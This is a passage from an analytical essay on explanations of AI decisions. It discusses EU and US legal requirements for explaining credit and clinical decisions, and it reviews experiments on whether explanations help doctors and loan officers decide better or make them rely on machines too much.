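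A letter that listed the four pieces of data, gave the score and the pass mark, and described the four changes in plain words would probably pass. The applicant may see at once that the missed payment is somebody else's. Once the bank corrects the record, the score rises to 610 and the loan goes through.

A harder case is a letter that says only that the applicant would have received the loan with an income of 28,000 euros. This is true, short and easy to understand, but it conceals the bank's use of the postcode. A bank that can choose which counterfactual to report will be tempted to choose the least embarrassing one. The letter should fail because it doesn't tell the applicant which data the bank used, but a court that looked only for a counterfactual might accept it.

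The postcode example also shows how contesting a decision differs from correcting it. The bank has the right postcode, and people who live there may repay less often on average. The applicant can still argue that a bank should not judge borrowers by their neighbours. If the bank agrees and stops using postcodes, its predictions may become less accurate. Someone who values explanations only for their effect on accuracy would count this as a loss, while a defender of the right to contest would say the applicant had raised a fair question and received an answer.

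Some objections rest on rules about which data a lender may use. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe new rules of this kind for consumer credit in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry. Lenders must assess borrowers on relevant and accurate financial information. They may not use sensitive data, such as health records, and should not take information from social networks. A letter admitting that the bank had used health records would explain the decision well, but it would also show that the decision was unlawful. Lenders therefore have a motive to leave such facts out of their explanations, which is another reason somebody other than the applicant must be able to inspect the program.

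### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, many lawyers thought it did not apply if a person seriously reviewed each case. In 2023 the Court of Justice broadened the right by holding that an agency's credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. But the right may still not cover an applicant whose loan officer weighs the program's advice against other evidence. That applicant can obtain the personal data the bank holds, but perhaps not an explanation of how the program used it.

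Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is wider. It covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but not to safety components of critical infrastructure. A program that helps a doctor choose a treatment will often be high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. That is a separate category, so in those cases the patient has no right to an explanation under Article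 86.

Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 should apply to any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The phrase "main elements of the decision" leaves some doubt about how much the organisation must explain about the program. Stanciu (2025) argues that the explanation should usually include the main elements of how the program produced its output, especially if the output carried a lot of weight. This will be difficult for a bank that bought an opaque program and does not know how it works.

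Two other articles deal with the decision-maker. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks, among other things. These requirements serve the bank's needs, but Article 13 does not require an explanation that the bank could pass on to an applicant. Article 14 requires developers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them.

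Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit scoring. It delayed the start for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 86's status is less clear. The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still start in August 2026, so on paper Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those that start in December 2027. One could argue that a credit-scoring program is already covered because Annex III lists it, or that no program is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies.

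The second reading seems stronger because of another provision that the Omnibus amended. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules begin, the Act will apply to those who supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) It would be odd if a bank had to explain decisions under Article 86 now but could stop in 2027 because its program predated the rules. On the second reading, a bank that installs a program in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR.

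### What an American clinician must be able to review

American law instead addresses the decision-maker's explanation through its definition of a medical device. Software that advises clinicians may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it counts as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, explains four criteria that software must meet to avoid being a device. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Under the fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient.

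The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, and why it is relevant;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including whether the data represent the clinician's own patients and how well it performed in clinical studies;
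- relevant facts about the patient at hand, including any missing or unexpected data.

Clinicians should also be able to see how the software applied its logic to this patient, such as which criteria in a treatment guideline the patient met. As in the European judgment, neither complexity nor commercial secrecy removes the need for an explanation in plain language. The FDA also warns against giving clinicians too much information, and suggests starting with what matters most to the decision.

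The FDA holds that software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion however good its explanation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke is therefore a device. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because people tend to rely too much on automatic suggestions. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because nothing prompted them, and both mistakes are more likely when they must act urgently.

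Software that fails the criterion is still lawful, but the FDA may examine whether it is safe and effective. The law sensibly leaves more to clinicians' judgement when they can examine the reasons for a recommendation, and lets a regulator ask for evidence that the software works when they cannot. The chest X-ray programs described earlier would be devices no matter what they explained, because they analyse images.

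The FDA gives two examples of programs that differ mainly in their explanations. Each program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments, one for a patient with cancer and the other for a patient with depression. In both cases the decision isn't urgent, and the clinician can see which patient data the program used.

The cancer program passes this test because it explains how its developers selected the studies, provides the full reports, and summarises each study's strength, including its size and whether it was randomised. It also shows the basis for its ranking, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient, and includes the warnings from the drugs' labels. An oncologist who disagrees with the program's first choice could find that the study supporting that drug included nobody over 70, and prefer the second drug for a patient of 82.

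The depression program fails because it does not provide the full studies, identify the ones that best match the patient, or give the warnings. A psychiatrist sees a ranked list and the data that went into it, but nothing that connects them. To question the first choice, the psychiatrist would have to redo the research from the beginning.

Even the cancer program lets the oncologist review only the grounds for a recommendation, which is less than checking that the answer is right.

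### Whether anyone has tested the reader

These rules generally don't require anyone to check whether the intended reader understands the explanation. The Court of Justice asks for an intelligible account, but a judge or an official will normally decide whether a letter is intelligible by reading it. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". Its cancer program passes partly because the oncologist "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, but a busy oncologist may open none of them. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a program could satisfy it even if no clinician ever reviewed a recommendation.

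This criticism is serious because earlier experiments found that people could do worse after getting a correct explanation, and that explanations language models rated highly did not teach people more. A lawyer's opinion of a letter's clarity may be no better than those ratings at predicting whether the letter helps its reader.

The law has a partial defence, because a court hearing one refused applicant's case cannot run an experiment with hundreds of people. An explanation may also be useful even if most recipients ignore it, because one person who understands it can expose a fault that affects everyone. CK's case, for example, changed what every credit agency in the EU has to explain. But this works only for faults that many people share. If the bank has recorded a stranger's missed payment against one applicant, that applicant is probably the only person who can notice the error.

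Successful appeals are not a good measure either. Someone who disputes a specific item in a refusal letter has shown some understanding of it, but most people who did not understand the letter stay silent, and so do most who understood it but accepted it or lacked the time to object. Few people would persist as long as CK did over a contract worth 10 euros a month. She was still trying to get a proper explanation more than five years after a court had ruled in her favour.

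A bank could test its letters at little cost. It could give volunteers a fictional applicant's records and a refusal letter, and plant an error in half of the letters, such as a missed payment that the records do not show. It would ask each volunteer which data the bank had used, what would have changed the result, and whether there was anything to dispute. If the volunteers with faulty letters rarely found the error, or those with correct letters often reported one, the bank would have to rewrite the letter, even if a court would have accepted it.

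## Whether explanations improve decisions

A refusal letter can give an applicant a clear reason without making the bank's decisions more accurate. The views described so far lead to different predictions about whether explanations help the people who make the decisions. Those who trust tested accuracy expect an explanation to add little to a reliable answer. Fok and Weld expect it to help only when it lets people verify the answer. Decision theorists expect the effect to vary by task, depending on what people don't already know and how well they use what they see.

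### Pooling the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older AI that classified or predicted things. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. If loan officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

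Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Whether the person or the machine was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, a program identified 73 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly, people 55 per cent, and people with the program 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the program scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and people with the program 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They suggested that researchers spend less effort on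 explanations.

That advice may be premature, because explanations can have an average effect of zero while helping in some conditions and harming in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments according to whether people learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with the machine did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.31, from 148 results). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this figure comes from only 24 results and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback may let people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. However, no experiment gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the experiments may explain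 the result. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time explanations did seem to matter, since AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output (p = 0.002).

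This is a correlation across experiments, and explanations may not have caused the larger gains. Suppose one team gives doctors a strong model that explains its answers, and their accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Another team gives crowd workers a weaker model that explains nothing, and their accuracy rises from 70 to 75 per cent. The gain is four times as large with explanations, even if nobody read them. In the 2026 data, crowd workers gained less than other participants, and people gained more where the AI was better than they were. Both patterns could make explanations look helpful when they are not. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, so they could not tell whether explanations themselves mattered or just tended to accompany features that did.

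They also did not correct for testing many features, but this is a smaller worry because a p-value of 0.002 would survive a standard correction for 20 comparisons. A more basic limitation is that they compared people who had AI with people who had none, so the gain includes any benefit from the AI's answer alone. To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment has to give some people the answer without it.

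### A trial with 101 radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger experiments with doctors. In late 2025, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

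Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Of these, 24 saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw one diagnosis with a chain of thought.

| | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy alone | 75% | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of the five) | 80% |
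| Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

(In the last row, the lower figures are for wrong diagnoses that GPT-4 supported with a correct explanation, and the higher figures are for cases where both were wrong. With a chain of thought, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation.)

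Only the group given the chain of thought did significantly better than the unaided group. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it wrote a chain of thought and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so radiologists who copied its diagnoses would have scored 5 points higher in the chain-of-thought group without reading any of the reasoning.

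Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with the chain of thought, 95.8 per cent with the five diagnoses, 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis and 77.6 per cent without AI. The chain of thought's lead over the bare diagnosis was now 4.4 points and not statistically significant. The percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases qualified, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The high scores also suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they are a poor test of whether reasoning helps radiologists catch its mistakes.

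In another analysis, Spitzer and colleagues kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought still did better than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.016). This is the trial's best evidence that the reasoning itself helped. It is weaker than a direct comparison because GPT-4 made five mistakes in one format and four in the other, so the two groups did not receive wrong advice about all the same patients, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. When the researchers instead adjusted for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote, the difference was about 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since an explanation might help by making a doctor spend longer on a case.

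Spitzer and colleagues think that the chain of thought helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. Their figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with a list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering a sixth possibility. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the chain of thought as with the bare diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both correct, they also accepted the diagnosis about equally often, 90.8 and 90.1 per cent of the time. The largest difference was in cases where GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis but explained it wrongly. Radiologists accepted 94.0 per cent of these diagnoses with a chain of thought and 81.2 per cent without one. The chain of thought may therefore have made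 them more willing to accept a correct diagnosis even when the reasoning was faulty, which would improve their scores but is not the purpose of an explanation.

GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, including those who could read its reasoning. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, but this trial can't show whether their explanations would help radiologists more or less.

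### Surgeons and dermatologists

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues showed each doctor the same AI answer without and then with an explanation, so that the advice was equal in both conditions. They asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most still in training, to judge from brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. The surgeons first judged each scan alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a heat map explaining it.

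The surgeons averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer and 88.5 per cent with the map as well. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the AI alone scored 88.0 per cent. After seeing the AI's answer, the surgeons were still wrong in 105 of 759 decisions, so they had plenty of room to improve. The map led them to change only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse.

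Jin and colleagues had tested 16 ways of making such maps and chosen the one most faithful to the model, so a more faithful map was not readily available. They think the maps failed because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong answer. The surgeons may also have been reluctant to give a third answer after already giving two, so the map might have had more influence if they had seen it together with the AI's answer.

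*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations closer to the way doctors talk. In the experiment, 76 dermatologists each classified 16 skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. In the second, they saw the same images with an explanation that named visual features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles and marked them on the image.

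Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, a rise that could easily be chance in such a small group.

The main weakness is that everyone saw the explanations second. No group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The dermatologists are therefore less likely to have remembered particular lesions, but they may still have become more practised at the task or more used to the AI.

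The results roughly match what Fok and Weld would predict. Surgeons could not verify a tumour's grade from a coloured region, and the maps hardly helped. Dermatologists could look for the features the explanation named, radiologists could compare a chain of thought with the scan, and both groups did somewhat better. But the tasks, doctors and study designs all differed, and the largest gain came from the trial in which the AI's answers were also better. A firmer test would keep the task the same and vary how easily people could check the explanation, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes.

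### What an informative trial needs

A trial of explanations needs a group that sees the machine's answer without one, a requirement that is easy to overlook when counting successes. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed AI explanations, 34 of which explicitly measured decisions. They classify 23 of the 34 as positive, including the study in which the neurosurgeons improved from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent. Most of that improvement came before the surgeons saw the map, as Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the review. The comparison with the answer alone also measures an explanation's behavioural value.

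Both groups should receive identical answers. With a language model, researchers can have the model write its reasoning and answer once, then hide the reasoning from one group. If they ask the model separately for an answer without reasoning, it may give a different one, as GPT-4 did in the radiologists' trial. A hospital choosing between two products may still want to know the combined effect of better answers and better explanations, but it shouldn't attribute that whole effect to the explanations.

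The researchers also need the machine's own score on the same cases, and they should report results separately for its right and wrong answers. Otherwise they may mistake an explanation that only persuades people for one that informs them. Suppose a machine is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and the only choices are to approve or refuse. Loan officers who see just its answer follow it in 85 per cent of the cases where it is right and 40 per cent of those where it is wrong, so they make 68 + 12 = 80 correct decisions. Now suppose an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to follow the machine, whether or not it is right. They then make 76 + 10 = 86 correct decisions. Their accuracy has risen by 6 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and now accept ten wrong answers instead of eight. The machine alone would have got 80 right, so the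 officers still improve on it, which the bank could not know without the machine's own score.

Small trials are likely to miss modest effects. With groups of 23 and 24 radiologists, the interval around the 7.2-point difference extended about 7 points each way. Narrowing it to 2 points each way with the same 20 cases would take nearly 300 radiologists in each group, about 12 times as many. The studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten clinicians.

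Researchers need fewer doctors if each one sees some cases with explanations and others without, because the comparison then doesn't depend on two groups of doctors being equally good. The drawback, as in the teaching trials, is that doctors remember the explanations when they reach cases without them. A radiologist who has learned from ten explanations what kinds of mistakes the machine makes may use that knowledge on cases without one, and the comparison would then understate the explanations' effect.

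Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They define four effects of having an algorithm's help. The same definitions work equally well for the effects of adding an explanation to an answer that every participant sees.

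Suppose a bank runs a trial for three months and compares loan officers on the last day. Officers who have never had explanations judge 70 per cent of applications correctly. Those who get explanations for the first time that day score 74 per cent, and those who have had them throughout score 71 per cent. Those who had explanations until the day before score 67 per cent.

- The immediate effect is what an explanation does at first sight: 74 − 70 = +4 points.
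- The habituation effect is what changes as people get used to explanations: 71 − 74 = −3 points.
- The global effect is the difference between always and never having them: 71 − 70 = +1 point, which is the sum of the two effects above.
- The skilling effect is what happens to people who lose them: 67 − 70 = −3 points.

A single-session experiment would have found a gain of 4 points and led the bank to expect too much. The bank might also have discovered, when the system first failed, that its officers had become worse at working without explanations. A single session could also understate the benefit, if people needed weeks to learn which explanations to distrust. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to have the help throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered times. Such a trial needs more people than a two-group comparison,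 since only a few start or stop at any one time.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical explanations and found none that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the machine, and none that measured patient outcomes. Only four of the studies took place during real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of Covid pneumonia, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, a system for grading narrowed arteries in the neck improved diagnosis at three hospitals. Ud Din and colleagues think the clinical setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation all matter. This is plausible, but these two studies differ in all three, so they cannot show which made the difference.

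### What would settle the question

A coordinated set of trials could test the rival predictions, though no single trial could settle the question for every kind of decision. Researchers would choose several tasks from medicine and lending, and independent judges would rate in advance how far each explanation let people verify the machine's answer. Professionals would then work for several months with no machine, with the machine's answer alone, or with the answer and an explanation. Half of each group would be told the correct answers as they worked, to test the pattern that Berger and colleagues found. In medicine, the researchers would also follow the patients.

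If explanations did not help even where people could easily check them and received feedback, institutions that wanted better decisions would do best to spend their money on more accurate machines and more thorough tests. If explanations helped only where the judges had rated the answers easy to verify, Fok and Weld would have been right, and there would be little point in explaining a forecast to a loan officer who cannot verify it. If the gains followed neither pattern, a hospital or bank would have to test each explanation on its own staff and cases before concluding that it helped.

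## Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

A trial may find that explanations made loan officers more accurate overall even though the officers caught fewer of the machine's mistakes. The bank would then have lost the safeguard it wanted from the officers.

Suppose an officer and a machine judge the same 100 applications separately. Both are right about 56, only the machine is right about 24, only the officer is right about 14, and neither is right about the other 6. The officer is therefore right about 70 and the machine about 80. The officer then sees the machine's answers and may change any decision, but never changes one that matches the machine's.

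| Who was right at first | Cases | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the machine | 24 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Only the officer | 14 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 | 94 |

With explanations, the officer accepts 20 of the machine's good corrections instead of 12, but resists its bad advice only 4 times out of 14 instead of 10. A trial that reported only average accuracy would show a two-point gain, to 80, and would not show that the officer catches fewer of the machine's errors. The machine alone also scores 80, so the bank could have done as well without the officer.

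### Measuring appropriate reliance

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that keep these cases apart. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which amount to this:

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong

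In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 12/24 (50 per cent) to 20/24 (83 per cent), while relative self-reliance falls from 10/14 (71 per cent) to 4/14 (29 per cent).

In the same figures, explanations make the officer more likely to follow the machine but worse at choosing when to follow it. Without explanations, the officer switches in 50 per cent of the disagreements where the machine is right and 29 per cent of those where it is wrong, a gap of 21 points. With explanations, the rates are 83 and 71 per cent, a gap of 12 points.

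An older measure of overreliance counts every case where the person's final answer matches the machine's wrong answer. By that count, the officer overrelies in 10 of the machine's 20 errors without explanations and in 16 with them. Both figures include the six cases where the officer had already made the same mistake alone, so the machine did not change the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured overreliance separately, 10 used relative AI reliance and 9 used relative self-reliance.

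Schemmer's measures require the person's answer from before they saw the machine's, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected it. At work, a loan officer may open the file and find the recommendation already there. Some evidence suggests that giving a first answer makes people better at noticing the machine's mistakes, so experiments that ask for one may overstate how well people notice them at work.

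All these measures grade a decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is unfair. Suppose a loan officer receives two identical applications and the machine gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the machine whenever it can be expected to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and defers to a machine that is right 99.999 per cent of the time has acted sensibly, even when the machine turns out to be wrong.

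On this standard, the officer in the example might do best to give way to the machine every time. They disagree in 38 cases, and the machine is right in 24 of them. An officer who cannot tell which 24 will score 80 by always giving way, which beats the 78 that came from resisting with only some idea of when the machine was wrong. But Fok and Weld acknowledge that someone who relies only on the machine's past record can never do better than the machine. To do better, the person must know something about the case at hand, as experienced photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow. A bank that only wants the highest average should judge its officers by their strategy, but one that employs them to catch errors also has to look at what happened in the 14 disagreements where the machine was wrong.

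### Wrong advice

An experiment found a pattern similar to the one in the example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that relative AI reliance was 0.3 to 32.9 per cent higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features. Relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. Both ranges come close to zero and the two comparisons use different baselines, so the size of the trade-off is very uncertain.

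A newer experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a small gain from explanations and no clear harm. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People failed to correct most of the wrong advice either way, overriding it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the paper, these results don't establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

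Professionals make the same mistake. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These figures do not predict how often a real tool would mislead its users, because a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

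It is unclear whether explanations protect people from bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, call the research mixed, citing Jabbour and colleagues (2023) among others, and note that some experiments found that explanations increased overreliance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. Similarly, in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as without one.

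### Readable models and unusual apartments

Rudin's readable models ought to make mistakes easier to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

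People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions more closely.

The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. It had no true price, but the estimate was much too high because the model counted the bathrooms without considering how few bedrooms there were. The odd combination should have made people suspicious, but those who could see the model's formula corrected the estimate less than those who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the United States as a whole (p < 0.001).

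Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. In their fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them, seeing the formula was almost no disadvantage.

These results don't refute Rudin's argument. The researchers who found the asthma rule were experts studying a whole model before anyone used it, whereas these participants were lay people pricing one apartment after another. Readability may help someone auditing a model much more than someone using it to decide a case.

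### Explanations that argue for the wrong answer

Language models can write a fluent case for a false conclusion. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose authors had written them to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and the others saw various kinds of help from Wikipedia or from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of claims people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation had reached the right verdict:

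| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Averaged over all claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for people who read the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, the people reading its explanations did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests they were not examining either very closely.

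No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the reasons. Each group also had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A more recent study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), had a similar result. People who used the machine's explanations more often tended to say they relied on the machine more (r = 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the machine less. These are only correlations, and people who already trusted the machine may have been more likely to use its explanations.

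Researchers can also test whether people read explanations critically by replacing the explanations with nonsense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, studied eight clinicians who set insulin doses, four with one to three years' experience and four with more. In the main part of the study, the clinicians saw a machine's recommended dose and then a list of the factors behind it. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the machine's dose and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then to 8.5 out of 10.

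For ten further cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians. The researchers conclude that poor explanations can do harm, which is plausible, but their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it could record harm when a doctor read nonsense and sensibly became less confident. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result justifies a larger test that reports accuracy and confidence separately.

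### Remedies and their costs

Cognitive forcing measures try to make people think before they accept an answer, often by having them decide before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that these measures can reduce overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few measures with a positive effect. In the third apartment experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

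The drawback is that the person has to do the whole job before getting any help. Fok and Weld warn that cognitive forcing increases mental load and can make the work slower, harder and less satisfying. A hospital that bought a program to save its radiologists time would lose most of that saving.

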